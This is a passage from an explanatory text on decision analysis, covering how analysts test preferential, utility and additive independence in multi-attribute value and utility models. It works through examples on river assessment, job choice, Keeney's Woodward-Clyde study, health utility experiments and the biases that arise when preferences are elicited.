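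The diagram shown to the experts had one line for the value of a river as all objectives improved together and another for the sum of the gains from improving each objective alone. These lines suggest that the synergy factor from the interviews is the second value divided by the first. If the separate gains add up to the full value, the factor is 1 and the rule is additive. If they add up to only half, the factor is 0.5.

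On this reading, the synergy factor is the sum of the weights w1, w2 and so on, and it must be below 1 when the objectives reinforce each other. The weights then determine the interaction constant k, because a river in the best state on every objective must score 1. The table shows the results for two objectives with equal weights.

| Synergy factor | Interaction constant k | One objective at its best, the other at its worst | Both halfway |
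|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The job seeker who ranks by (1 + 4a)(1 + 4b) fits the same pattern, with a synergy factor of one third and an interaction constant of 24. If an analyst took a synergy factor of 0.5 from an interview and put it into the formula as k, the model would be nearly additive, even though the expert had expressed a strong preference for balance.

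The experts' synergy factors differed by 0.4 or more in 11 of 27 cases (41%). Since the four possible values are 0.25 apart, these factors were at least two steps apart. For the top level of the hierarchy, two experts chose 1, one chose 0.5 and one chose 0.25. The fifth based the whole assessment on the biological state, so had nothing to combine.

Weights differed by 0.4 or more in only 14% of cases, and Langhans and Lienert conclude that the weights were quite robust and the synergy factors were not. The comparison is a little unfair because the weights within a branch sum to 1 and were typically between 0.2 and 0.3, so they seldom had room to differ by 0.4. The engineer always chose a synergy factor of 1, which also produced a large gap wherever another expert chose 0.5 or less for the same objective. Still, the experts did disagree about the synergy factors, and this gives some support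 to the engineer's worry about manipulation, because whoever sets the factor can decide how heavily to penalize a river for uneven results. Langhans and Lienert suspect that the experts had no settled opinions because the multiplicative rule was new to all of them, and that the interview protocol may need improving.

### What the experts' choices say about independence

The experts in Langhans and Lienert's study picked a rule after hearing it described. They were not asked whether two hypothetical rivers were equally good, or whether a trade-off between two objectives changed when a third objective changed. Someone could like the idea that objectives reinforce each other and still compare two particular rivers as an additive model predicts. The word "synergy" could also have encouraged experts to pick that rule, since it sounds like a property of healthy rivers.

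The experts' reasons raise a related problem. Two of them multiplied the physical, chemical and biological states because they are strongly connected in a river. The fish ecologist added them because he thought them largely separate, and noted that fish may show no effects even in a chemically impaired river. These are facts about how rivers work. Clean water may cause fish to thrive even if the value of cleaner water does not depend on how many fish there are.

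Even if the choices reflect preferences accurately, most of them don't count against preferential independence. The experts scored each indicator separately. Five of the six insisted on drawing the curves themselves, and the researchers then checked the curves with questions about which improvements were equally valuable. The scores therefore measured strength of preference, and choosing the multiplicative rule for a branch means these scores shouldn't be added. Difference independence then fails within the branch, but preferential independence holds because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

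Mixing multiplication and addition, however, can violate preferential independence. The fish ecologist multiplied at lower levels and added at the top. A simplified version of his ranking might be (1 + 4a)(1 + 4b) + c, where a is the state of the trout, b the state of another fish and c the chemical state. Going from 0 to 1 on trout adds 4 when the other fish is at its worst and 20 when it is at its best, while an improvement in the chemical state is worth the same in both cases, so the trade-off between trout and water chemistry depends on the other fish. The usual test of this pair would reveal the violation if the analyst varied the state of the other fish.

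Later Swiss studies came closer to such a test. *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019) describes a method for eliciting several trade-offs between the same attributes, starting from different levels, and finding statistically which formula best fits the answers. When the method was applied to four experts' assessments of the ecological state of rivers, non-additive formulas proved relevant. Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) asked officials and environmental consultants about the ideal shape of a lake shore and obtained strongly non-additive functions. The participants in these studies wanted to judge how close an ecosystem was to a good natural state, so the results may not carry over to choices among jobs or houses.

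A recent method makes the balanced question into a measurement. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), stakeholders make indifference statements about hypothetical alternatives, and the analyst uses their answers to set one number, γ, in a weighted power mean:

V = (w1·v1^γ + w2·v2^γ + ...)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, this is the additive model. Suppose a person who weights two attributes equally says that scoring 0.25 on both is as good as scoring 1 on one and 0 on the other. Then γ is 0.5, since (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0)² = 0.25. Raising V to the power γ removes the outer exponent without changing the ranking, which leaves a weighted sum of the square roots of the scores. The person's answer is therefore not evidence of dependent preferences.

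## What else must be asked when outcomes are uncertain?

The questions so far have described every alternative as certain, with a stated salary and journey. In a real job, a bonus may not be paid and the office may move. An analyst can treat such a job as a gamble, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A person who passes every test so far ranks the outcomes consistently, but that ranking doesn't determine which gambles they would take.

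### Two people with one ranking

Suppose two job seekers both rank jobs by salary minus €1,200 for each weekly hour of travel, and call the result the job's worth. They agree about every pair of jobs whose salary and travel time are certain. One firm offers a job that will be worth €64,000 if the firm wins a contract and €36,000 if it doesn't, which are equally likely. Another offers a job that is certain to be worth €49,500.

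The first job seeker judges the gamble by its average worth, €50,000, and takes it. The second judges it by the average of the square roots of its two possible worths. In thousands of euros, the square roots of 64 and 36 are 8 and 6, which average 7, the square root of 49. To the second job seeker, the gamble is therefore only as good as a certain €49,000, so they take the safe job. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of jobs whose worth is certain, so the two people would give the same answers to any question about such jobs.

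Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, explains how to obtain the utilities from a person's answers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome in between, the analyst asks what probability of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would be exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain. That probability is the outcome's utility. If the person then swaps every outcome in a gamble for an equally good chance of the best one, the total chance of the best outcome is the gamble's expected utility.

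Any transformation of a value function that keeps the order of the alternatives represents the same preferences when outcomes are certain. A utility function must also preserve every choice between gambles, so the only transformations allowed are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. A person's value function can therefore be additive while their utility function is not.

### Gambles on one attribute

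An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it, with the others held fixed, don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced the idea. The analyst tests for it much as for preferential independence, except that the tie is between a gamble and a sure amount of the attribute.

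1. "Job A pays €40,000 or €80,000 a year, depending on the toss of a coin. Job B pays a fixed salary. Both have one hour of travel and one office day a week. What would job B have to pay for you to find the two equally good?"
2. "Now suppose both jobs have two hours of travel and five office days. Job B pays the salary you just named. Is one of them better, or are they equally good?"
3. Repeat with other salaries in the gamble and other levels of travel and office days.

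Analysts call the answer at step 1 the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Someone who names €54,000 and then still finds the jobs equally good passes the first round.

A guaranteed outcome is a gamble with only one possible result, so an attribute that is utility independent is also preferentially independent. However, a preferentially independent attribute may not be utility independent. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their total income over two years always wants more in either year and would always exchange a euro in one year for a euro in the other. Suppose their boss will toss a coin to decide whether next year's bonus is €30,000 or nothing. If they earn €10,000 this year, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed bonus of €10,000. If they earn €24,000, it is as good as a guaranteed €12,000. They take risks more readily when they already have more, so next year's bonus is not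 utility independent of this year's income.

Health and wealth can interact in the same way. Abbas constructs a utility function for a cancer patient who is choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. At the best quality of life, an even chance of consuming $1 million or nothing is worth a certain $500,000. At a quality of life of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same gamble is worth about $410,000.

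One attribute can be utility independent of another without the reverse being true. Suppose a person's utility is (a + ab + b²)/3, where a is the score for salary and b the score for the journey, each from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Whatever the journey, utility rises in a straight line with the salary score, so preferences among gambles on salary stay the same. Preferences among gambles on the journey, however, depend on the salary. With the worst salary, an even chance of the best or the worst journey is as good as a certain journey scoring 0.71, but with the best salary it is only as good as one scoring 0.62. An analyst who has confirmed that salary is utility independent of the journey still doesn't know whether the journey is utility independent of salary.

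### Gambles on two attributes at once

Additive utility also requires additive independence, which means that the person's preferences depend only on the odds for each attribute separately, not on how the levels are combined. The test is a comparison of two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €80,000 and a twenty-minute journey | €40,000 and a two-hour journey |
| Gamble 2 | €80,000 and a two-hour journey | €40,000 and a twenty-minute journey |

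Both gambles give an even chance of each salary and an even chance of each journey. If utility is a sum of a salary term and a journey term, the expected utility of either gamble is half the total of the same four terms, so the person must be indifferent between them. Someone who prefers either gamble therefore can't have an additive utility function. They might prefer Gamble 2 to avoid any risk of the worst of both, or Gamble 1 because a high salary is worth little without the time to spend it.

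The condition has had several names. von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, follows Raiffa in calling it marginality, and calls a preference for the more balanced gamble multivariate risk aversion.

This test differs from the balanced question in the previous section, which compared a lopsided job with a balanced one when both were certain. Take a person who ranks certain jobs by the plain average of the two scores and whose utility is the square root of that average. This person is indifferent between a certain job that scores 1 and 0 and one that scores 0.5 on both. In the coin-toss test, however, they prefer Gamble 2, because each of its outcomes has an average score of 0.5 and a utility of 0.71, while Gamble 1 has an expected utility of 0.5. Their utility function is therefore not additive, even though their value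 function is.

### One more test and two possible formulas

Testing every attribute for utility independence, and then every pair for additive independence, would take many gambles. A theorem in an appendix to Keeney's Woodward-Clyde report makes most of these tests unnecessary. Suppose there are at least three attributes, and one of them, say salary, forms a preferentially independent pair with each of the others. If salary is also utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum or a product. Besides the pair checks described earlier, the analyst then needs only one test with gambles, however many attributes there are.

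The independent pairs guarantee that some sum of scores ranks the outcomes known for certain, so utility must be an increasing function of that sum. Changing the levels of the other attributes adds a constant to the sum. Under utility independence, this shift can stretch the salary curve or move it up or down, but can't change its shape. Among continuous increasing curves, only straight lines and exponentials have this property. A straight line leaves the sum as it is, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so only these two forms remain. The logarithm and the square root both bend less as the total grows, which is why the person with two years of income failed the test.

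Langhans and Lienert's formula for rivers covers both cases if utilities u1 to un replace its scores and constants k1 to kn replace its weights. The constant k1 is the utility of an outcome with the first attribute at its best and all the others at their worst. If k1 to kn sum to 1, the interaction constant k is 0 and the formula becomes a weighted sum. k is negative if they sum to more than 1 and positive if they sum to less.

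Two attributes make the arithmetic easy to follow. The theorem as stated needs three, but with two the formula still holds if each attribute is utility independent of the other, and it simplifies to

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k·k1·k2·u1·u2

The analyst describes a certain job with €80,000 and a two-hour journey, and a gamble between the best job (€80,000 and twenty minutes) and the worst job, then asks what chance of the best job would make the two options equally good. Suppose the person says 60%, and gives the same answer for a certain job with €40,000 and a twenty-minute journey. Then k1 and k2 are both 0.6. The best job must have a utility of 1, so 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.36k = 1, and k is −0.2/0.36, or about −0.56. Gamble 2 always ends in one of the two mixed jobs, so its expected utility is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for Gamble 1.

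| k1 and k2 | k | Worth of Gamble 1 | Worth of Gamble 2 | Gain from the best journey at the worst salary | Gain from the best journey at the best salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each | 4.44 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 each | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 each | −0.99 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the analyst assumed additivity, the two equal answers would go into the model as weights of 0.5 each. The model would then rate a certain job with €80,000 and a two-hour journey no better than Gamble 1. But the person finds the certain job clearly better, and would give it up only for at least a 60% chance of the best job.

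Langhans and Lienert's numbers described states that were certain, and a constant found with gambles can have the opposite sign from one found without them. For instance, the person with the square-root utility shows no interaction between the scores when jobs are certain.

The multiplicative formula uses a single constant k for every interaction, so if salary and journey can partly stand in for each other, the formula assumes the same of salary and office days, and of journey and office days. Abbas gives a longer formula, from Keeney and Raiffa, for the case where each attribute on its own is utility independent of the rest but larger groups may not be. It has a separate constant for every group of attributes, which makes seven constants for three attributes and 1,023 for ten.

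### The utility function at Woodward-Clyde

Keeney also criticized Woodward-Clyde's 1972 value function because it could not be used to judge policies with uncertain results. Once Nair had accepted that every pair of the ten revised attributes was preferentially independent, the theorem required only one attribute to be utility independent. Keeney and Nair tested retained earnings, the part of the fees that the company keeps. Keeney reports that this attribute passed, and that others also passed when he checked them for consistency, but he gives none of the answers.

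Nair's answers fixed the curve for retained earnings, which ran from 0 to 8% of fees. He found a certain 2% as good as an even chance of 0 or 8%, so 2% has a utility of 0.5. A certain 0.75% was as good as an even chance of 0 or 2%, which gives it a utility of 0.25. A certain 4% was as good as an even chance of 2% or 8%, which gives it a utility of 0.75. To check the curve, Keeney asked about a gamble with a 75% chance of 8% and a 25% chance of nothing. Nair found it as good as a certain 4%, as the curve predicts.

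To find the ten constants, Keeney then asked Nair to imagine a company at its worst on every attribute and say which one he would most like to see at its best. He chose retained earnings first and formal training second. Nine indifference questions about outcomes without uncertainty gave the ratios between the constants. Nair had found 3% of retained earnings as good as the best growth in the retirement plan. That 3% has a utility of 0.66 on the curve, so the retirement plan's constant is 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings.

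A value function needs only the ratios of the constants, but a utility function also needs their size, and finding that size required a question that Keeney calls difficult. Nair had to compare a certain outcome, with retained earnings at 8% of fees and the other nine attributes at their worst, with a gamble that would put all ten attributes at either their best or their worst. By trial and error, Nair settled on 0.67 as the chance of the best outcome that made the two options equally good.

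That answer made the ten constants sum to 4.505, whereas an additive function requires a sum of 1. With the same ratios between the constants, the answer would have had to be about 0.15 for the function to be additive. If ten constants sum to 4.505, k must lie between −1 and −0.997, whatever their individual values.

Economists would call attributes with such a low k substitutes, although Keeney took the low value as a sign of high complementarity. In the usual sense, two attributes are complements if an improvement in one is worth more when the other is good, which happens when k is positive. With k close to −1, improvements are worth less when other things are already good. The best retirement plan on its own has a utility of 0.44, but adding it to the best retained earnings raises utility by only about 0.15, from 0.67 to about 0.82.

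The committee's reasons fit this reading. Its members felt that if retained earnings were high, the company could "take care of" the other attributes by adopting the right policies. They thought this was less true over longer periods. The company could stand a bad year on most attributes and make up for it in the next, but waiting five years to spend the money was much less attractive. Nair's answer to the difficult question was 0.75 when the attributes stood for a single year and 0.67 when they stood for three-year averages.

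Keeney tested how much depended on the 0.67 by calculating what different answers would imply for two other gambles. One compared the certainty of a company halfway up the utility curve on all ten attributes with a gamble between the best and worst possible companies. With 0.67, the certain company has a utility of more than 0.92, so Nair would have to turn down a 90% chance of the best company if the other 10% meant the worst. Nair kept his answer after looking at such implications.

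The value of 0.67 may have been too high. Filko (2013), in *Momentous Choices*, a thesis on decisions about health and housing, notes that questions of this form are known to produce utilities that are too high. The usual explanation is that people don't weigh probabilities at face value. No plausible correction would bring 0.67 down to 0.15, so the function still appears not to have been additive, though the exact strength of the substitution is less certain.

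### Additive models that predict well and fail the test

Keeney's assessment shows what a few executives preferred. Von Winterfeldt summarises four early experiments that looked for additive utility in groups of people.

In 1967, Amos Tversky asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell riskless combinations of cigarettes and candy, and gambles for one or the other. An additive model described the prices of the riskless combinations very well. The utilities derived from these combinations and from the gambles agreed only if the subjective probabilities didn't sum to 1. Otherwise, they differed consistently. The additive model still fitted the prices of gambles over both goods extremely well. Von Winterfeldt points out that the mismatch needn't count against expected utility theory, since a non-additive utility function would produce it too.

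Von Winterfeldt's 1971 study used apartments that differed in distance from campus and in transport. People's answers about apartments without risk supported an additive model, but when the gambles were arranged like the two coin tosses above, people systematically violated additive independence. In 1972, Fischer found that the utility function implied by people's choices between gambles for used cars deviated significantly from additivity. In both studies, an additive utility function still agreed well with people's overall preferences. Delbeke and Fauville tested additive independence directly in 1974, using holidays that differed in place and means of travel, and types of job at different salaries. They found some violations even among people whose preferences for outcomes without risk were additive, but they had too few participants and questions for firm conclusions. A larger experiment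 by von Winterfeldt in 1976, with gambles for gasoline and ground beef, also found a strong preference for the balanced gamble.

An additive model can predict a person's preferences well and still fail a direct test, because overall agreement is a weak check. For the person with k1 = k2 = 0.6, the correlation between their utilities and an additive model with equal weights is 0.99 across the nine jobs that combine utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 on salary and journey. Yet the additive model does not capture this person's preference between the two coin tosses at all. Von Winterfeldt cites an argument by Dawes and Corrigan that additive models will approximate other preferences well whenever more of each attribute is better and people answer with some error. A high correlation is therefore nearly guaranteed, so an analyst choosing between risky options needs the direct test.

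The failures could also have another explanation. In many theories of how people actually choose, a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight other than 0.5. Suppose a person's utility is additive with constants of 0.5 each, but they give an even chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.45. Both outcomes of Gamble 2 have a utility of 0.5, so the gamble is worth 0.5 whatever the weights. Gamble 1 is worth only 0.45. This person would choose Gamble 2 and appear to violate additive independence, although salary and journey don't interact in their utility. The early experiments can't distinguish this weighting of probabilities from a utility function that isn't additive.

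The test for utility independence is safer in this respect. It compares the same gamble with the same certain amount twice, so an unusual weight affects both rounds equally.

### Life and health

Health economists have tested utility independence more than anyone else, because the quality-adjusted life year, with its product of length and quality, depends on it. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011), in *Utility independence of multiattribute utility theory is equivalent to standard sequence invariance*, show how little it takes to justify the product. If length of life is utility independent of health, then

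U = f(health)·V(years) + g(health)

for some functions f, g and V, with f positive. Nobody cares what their health would be during a life of zero length, so at zero years utility must be the same for every state of health. That forces g to be a constant, which the analyst can set to 0, and the product remains.

In the direct test, people would say how many certain years in good health are as good as an even chance of 10 or 40 years in good health, then answer again with chronic back pain in every outcome. Bleichrodt and colleagues think this makes independence look better supported than it is. Since back pain appears in every outcome, people may ignore it to simplify the question before considering whether it changes what they want. Their answers would then agree for a reason unrelated to their preferences.

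Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a test that gives people less to ignore. It uses a standard sequence, a series of levels equally spaced in utility. A coin toss decides the outcome throughout.

1. "Option A gives 50 years in full health on heads and 10 years with back pain on tails. Option B gives 45 years in full health on heads. How many years with back pain would it have to give on tails for you to find the two equally good?" Suppose the answer is 12.
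2. Put 12 years in place of 10 in option A and ask again. Suppose the answer is 15, and that the next round gives 19. Each step makes up for the same loss of five years on heads, so 10, 12, 15 and 19 are equally spaced in utility.
3. Change the health state on tails from back pain to poor eyesight. Keep 10 years in option A and 12 in option B, and find the number of healthy years on heads in option B that makes the options equal. This bridging question sets the new loss on heads so that the first step is the same as before.
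4. Continue the sequence with poor eyesight. If length of life is utility independent of health, the person must again say 15 and then 19.

The weight the person gives to heads is the same in every question, so it cancels when the analyst compares the steps. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that, if length of life is preferentially independent of health and utility varies without gaps, all such sequences agree exactly when utility independence holds. The health states on heads and tails differ, so the person can't drop health from the question as easily. The drawback is that each answer is used in the next question, so errors carry over, though simulations that Bleichrodt and colleagues cite suggest that this isn't a serious problem. Their paper describes the method but reports no experiment with it.

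Direct tests of utility independence have given it mixed support. Filko describes a 2007 study in which Spencer and Robinson asked about lives where health changed from one five-year period to the next, and found utility independence in six of eight tests. In their first experiment, they put the two halves of each test one after the other, which makes it easy to repeat an answer.

Filko and Han Bleichrodt tested the two halves separately in their own experiment. Sixty students at Erasmus University Rotterdam imagined lives made up of three twenty-year periods, in health that ranged from no problems to moderate problems on four of five aspects. In one test, both options gave the same health for the first twenty years, and the student chose between a riskier and a safer prospect for the remaining forty. A series of choices narrowed down the probability of the better outcome at which the student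 found the two options equally good. The researchers then changed the first twenty years from perfect health to slightly worse health in all outcomes. Under utility independence, the probability should have stayed the same.

Filko also tested a version of additive independence that allows for unusual weights on probabilities. Put simply, suppose a person is indifferent between two gambles with the same odds for the middle twenty years but different odds for the first twenty. If the middle years then become worse by the same amount in both gambles, the condition requires the person to stay indifferent. Filko admits this is a strong demand. Someone whose middle and final years are now bad may prefer the gamble with at least some chance of twenty good years.

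Among the 57 students who completed the tasks properly, Filko found no significant differences in the three tests of this additive condition and only one in the four tests of utility independence. Individual students' answers fit the two conditions much less closely. The method alone could make two answers differ by up to 0.08, so Filko counted violations using that threshold and a looser one of 0.13, which allows for vague preferences.

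| Condition | Answers more than 0.08 apart | Answers more than 0.13 apart | Students with no violation at 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive condition (3 tests) | 66% | 51% | 12 of 57 |
| Utility independence (4 tests) | 46% | 32% | 14 of 57 |

The averages looked good because some students' answers rose while others' fell. This may be acceptable for a health service that sets one policy for everybody, but an analyst helping one patient choose a treatment can't rely on the averages, because that patient may well have preferences that don't fit. Filko also suggests that earlier studies rejected the product formula, for health that stays the same throughout life, because they assumed that people follow expected utility theory. A 2004 study he cites, by Doctor and colleagues, allowed for departures from the theory and found no violations.

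The students considered only moderate health problems, partly to avoid states that people can bear for only a limited time. Someone who would rather live five years in severe pain than twenty prefers more years in good health but fewer in pain. For that person, length of life is not preferentially independent of health, so it can't be utility independent either. Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, tested whether people prefer a longer life whatever their health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018), in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, examined the related assumption that people give the same extra weight to losing years, compared with gaining them, in every state of health.

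Many current surveys leave out gambles. Respondents choose between lives whose health and length are certain, and researchers fit a statistical model that multiplies the two. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, an interview study with Australian adults, notes that other researchers dispute whether respondents think this way. Even if they do, their answers only show how they rank lives without risk. Two patients with the same ranking may still differ on whether to risk an operation, because that is a choice between gambles.

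## How far can answers to indifference questions be trusted?

Nearly every test so far starts from two options that a respondent has called equally good, so it works only if the respondent is truly indifferent between them. In his experiment with gasoline and ground beef, von Winterfeldt found that people could call two options equally good and then prefer one of them when asked the same question again.

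### Gasoline and ground beef

The 18 subjects were students, mostly graduates, and staff at the University of Southern California. They compared coin-toss gambles that paid up to 16 gallons of gasoline and 10 pounds of ground beef. Von Winterfeldt wanted goods about which tastes differ, but not too much. He argued that preferences among football seats mostly follow how well one can see, while preferences among mixtures of coffee, sugar and milk are too personal to generalise from. Subjects received $12 for three to five hours and knew that they would play some of the gambles for real afterwards, according to their answers.

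In the matching stage, subjects filled in the amount that made two options equally good. For example, they stated how many gallons for certain were as good as an even chance of 16 gallons or nothing, and how many gallons were as good as 10 pounds of beef. They answered in writing, discussed their reasoning with the experimenter, and answered again. The experimenter then rechecked each figure with a series of choices.

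In the checking stage, the experimenter added the same thing to both sides of a tie. Suppose a subject had called 6 gallons for certain as good as the toss for 16. In one check, the experimenter added 5 pounds of beef to every outcome and asked the subject to compare the two options again. If the tie was between two bundles received for certain, such as some beef and some gasoline, each bundle became the prize for heads, and both gambles paid the same prize for tails. For each of the 45 checks, subjects marked the better gamble (or both, if indifferent), rated the strength of the preference from 0 to 100, and named a sum of money worth as much as each gamble. They repeated all the checks within two days.

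If the independence conditions held, subjects would have been indifferent every time. The table shows their 324 answers for each of the four ties in which they had supplied a figure.

| Original tie | Preferred the side with their own figure | Indifferent | Preferred the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 16 gallons or nothing = x gallons for certain | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Even chance of 10 pounds of beef or nothing = x pounds for certain | 67% | 17% | 16% |
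| 10 pounds of beef = x gallons | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| 10 pounds of beef = 5 pounds of beef and x gallons | 60% | 24% | 17% |

At face value, every independence condition failed, including the principle in expected utility theory that a prize common to two gambles shouldn't affect the choice between them. But in one of the checks on the gasoline toss, neither gamble contained any beef, so the check repeated an indifference question the subject had already answered. Subjects preferred the certain gasoline 80% of the time and were indifferent only 12% of the time. In the equivalent check on beef, they preferred the certain beef 75% of the time. Dependence between the two goods can't explain these answers, because only one good was on offer.

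Comparing the checks with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original tie. Subjects preferred the certain gasoline in 80% of answers when there was no beef, 75% when every outcome included 5 pounds and 81% when every outcome included 10. By this measure, the amount of beef had no clear effect on how they felt about a gamble on gasoline. In cash values, however, the certain side's advantage grew from $0.83 to $1.53 as the beef increased, which hints at an effect. For gambles on beef, it grew from $0.53 to $1.76 as the gasoline increased, and only this difference was statistically significant. Von Winterfeldt concluded that he could not reject utility independence.

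### The preference for balance is a separate finding

Subjects should also be indifferent between winning 16 gallons on heads and winning them on tails, since the coin is fair. Neither side contains an amount that the subject filled in, so these checks are free of the bias towards the matched side. When the beef was the same for heads and tails, subjects were indifferent in 100%, 100% and 94% of answers.

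Subjects were no longer indifferent when the beef also depended on the coin. One gamble gave 16 gallons on heads and 10 pounds of beef on tails, while the other gave nothing on heads and both prizes on tails. Subjects preferred the first gamble in 81% of answers and the second in 11%. When the experimenter moved the beef from tails to heads in both gambles, the second gamble had one prize on each side, and 78% of answers favoured it. The cash values of 15 of the 18 subjects followed the same pattern.

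This is a real failure of additive independence. Subjects said they would rather win something whichever way the coin fell, and they didn't change their minds when von Winterfeldt pointed out that both gambles gave the same odds for each good.

The two effects also appear together. In the tie between a gamble on beef and a certain amount of beef, the gasoline could make the gamble either balanced or lopsided. Subjects preferred the certain beef 77% of the time when the gamble was lopsided and only 47% when it was balanced. An analyst who pooled all the checks would see widespread failure and couldn't tell how much of it reflected what people wanted.

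Repeating the questions didn't expose the bias. Across the two sessions, 78.4% of answers were identical and only 8.0% switched from one gamble to the other, so the subjects were making the same mistake consistently. Changing the type of answer didn't expose it either, since subjects gave the gamble they preferred a lower cash value in only 1.9% of checks. But this agreement is weak evidence that the type of answer doesn't matter, because each subject gave all three answers on one sheet, after the experimenter had told them that preferences and cash values should agree.

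Von Winterfeldt considered two explanations for the bias. One is anchoring, in which people start from a convenient number and adjust it too little. A toss for 16 gallons or nothing averages 8 gallons. Someone who dislikes risk and is really indifferent between the toss and 5 certain gallons might start at 8, stop at 6, and then prefer 6 certain gallons to the toss. But a risk-seeker whose true figure is 11 would stop at 10 and then prefer the toss. Six of the subjects were risk-seeking about gasoline, yet most subjects showed the bias in the same direction, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

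The other explanation was the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1975 hypothesis that when people have to choose between two options they have matched, they pick the one that is better on the more important attribute. This fits the two ties between the goods, since all the subjects considered gasoline more useful than beef. It fits the other ties only if we assume that certainty counts as the more important attribute.

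### Naming a figure and making a choice

Slovic's idea later became part of a general account of matching and choice, which Tversky and colleagues first published in 1988. They proposed that people give more weight to the more prominent attribute, the one they consider more important, when choosing than when matching.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a study of two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the programmes, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people answered a matching question instead, in which a person might see the complete programme with its cost and name the cost at which the partial one would be equally good. Anyone who answers $400,000 must prefer the partial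 programme at $250,000. Based on the matching answers, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests that the task may change the weights because it changes people's goal, with the prominent attribute weighing more when they try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal. The experiments in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* show that tasks other than choice and matching also differ in this way. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave them a monetary value. Results for rating scales fell in between.

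In the standard test for preferential independence, people first name a figure and then make a choice. Suppose the number of office days doesn't affect how much a job seeker values a shorter journey. They value an hour less of daily travel at €6,000 when naming figures, but at €7,500 when choosing, because they give the journey more weight in choices. With five office days, they say that a job with one hour of travel would have to pay €44,000 to match a job with two hours that pays €50,000. The analyst then changes both jobs to one office day and asks which is better. The job seeker picks the shorter journey, because it now feels worth €7,500 and they give up only €6,000 for it, and the analyst wrongly concludes that preferential independence fails.

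The same mixture can also hide a real dependence. Suppose another job seeker would name €6,000 with five office days and €4,800 with one. If they give the journey a quarter more weight when choosing, the €4,800 becomes €6,000. They then call the two jobs equally good and pass the test, although their trade-off is a fifth lower with one office day.

The remedy is to ask the same kind of question before and after the change, using either a request for a figure or a series of choices both times. Offering a choice before changing the office days, as advised earlier, has the same purpose, since the job seeker with independent preferences would have picked the shorter journey before the change as well.

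The wording must also stay the same throughout the test. In *Accurate Quality Elicitation in a Multi-attribute Choice Setting*, Im (2023) valued the same consumer products with two lists of questions. One asked people to choose between the product and a sum of money, and the other gave them money and asked whether they would buy the product at various prices. Values from the buying list were 35% lower on average, and more than 70% of the subjects gave lower values on it. For a job seeker, "What would you have to be paid to accept the longer journey?" and "How much salary would you give up for the shorter one?" differ in a similar way. If an analyst asked the first question for jobs with five office days and the second for jobs with one, a gap of this size could easily look like dependence.

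### The attribute that serves as currency

Matching has a further bias that depends on which level the analyst leaves blank. Under Tversky's principle of scale compatibility, an attribute gets more weight when it is compatible with the kind of answer people have to give. Salary counts for more when they answer in euros, and journey time counts for more when they answer in minutes.

Suppose a job pays €50,000 with a 60-minute journey, and the person would say on reflection that 30 minutes of travel are worth €6,000, or €200 a minute. The analyst can ask about this trade-off in two directions.

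1. "Another job has a 90-minute journey. What would it have to pay to be equally good?" Since salary gets extra weight, a smaller rise is enough, and the person says €55,000. The trade-off comes to €167 a minute.
2. "Another job pays €56,000. What journey would make it equally good?" Minutes now get extra weight, so a smaller increase cancels the gain, and the person says 85 minutes. The trade-off comes to €240 a minute.

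In *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (1993), Philippe Delquié found that trade-offs depended on whether people traded X against Y or Y against X. His experiments followed up an earlier finding that people's attitudes to a gamble seem to differ depending on whether they state a probability or a certain amount. The earlier researchers had blamed the way the questions were framed, but Delquié controlled for framing and still found the inconsistency. His data supported the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it serves as the "currency".

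Asking in both directions is therefore an easy way to check any trade-off. If the answers agree, the currency isn't distorting them. If they don't, the true figure probably lies between them. In the example, the extra weight is a fifth in each direction, and the square root of the product of the two rates is €200, the true figure. This calculation depends on the bias being equally strong in both directions, which the analyst can't verify. Delquié (1997), in *Bi-Matching*, proposed a procedure to reduce the bias in the answers themselves. The name is short for bidimensional matching, because the answer involves both attributes instead of one.

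A test of independence is less vulnerable to this bias than an estimate of weights. Someone who answers €55,000 both with five office days and with one has shown the same trade-off twice, even if both answers are €1,000 too low. But if the analyst asks for a salary in one half of the test and for minutes in the other, the rates of €167 and €240 would look like dependence on office days.

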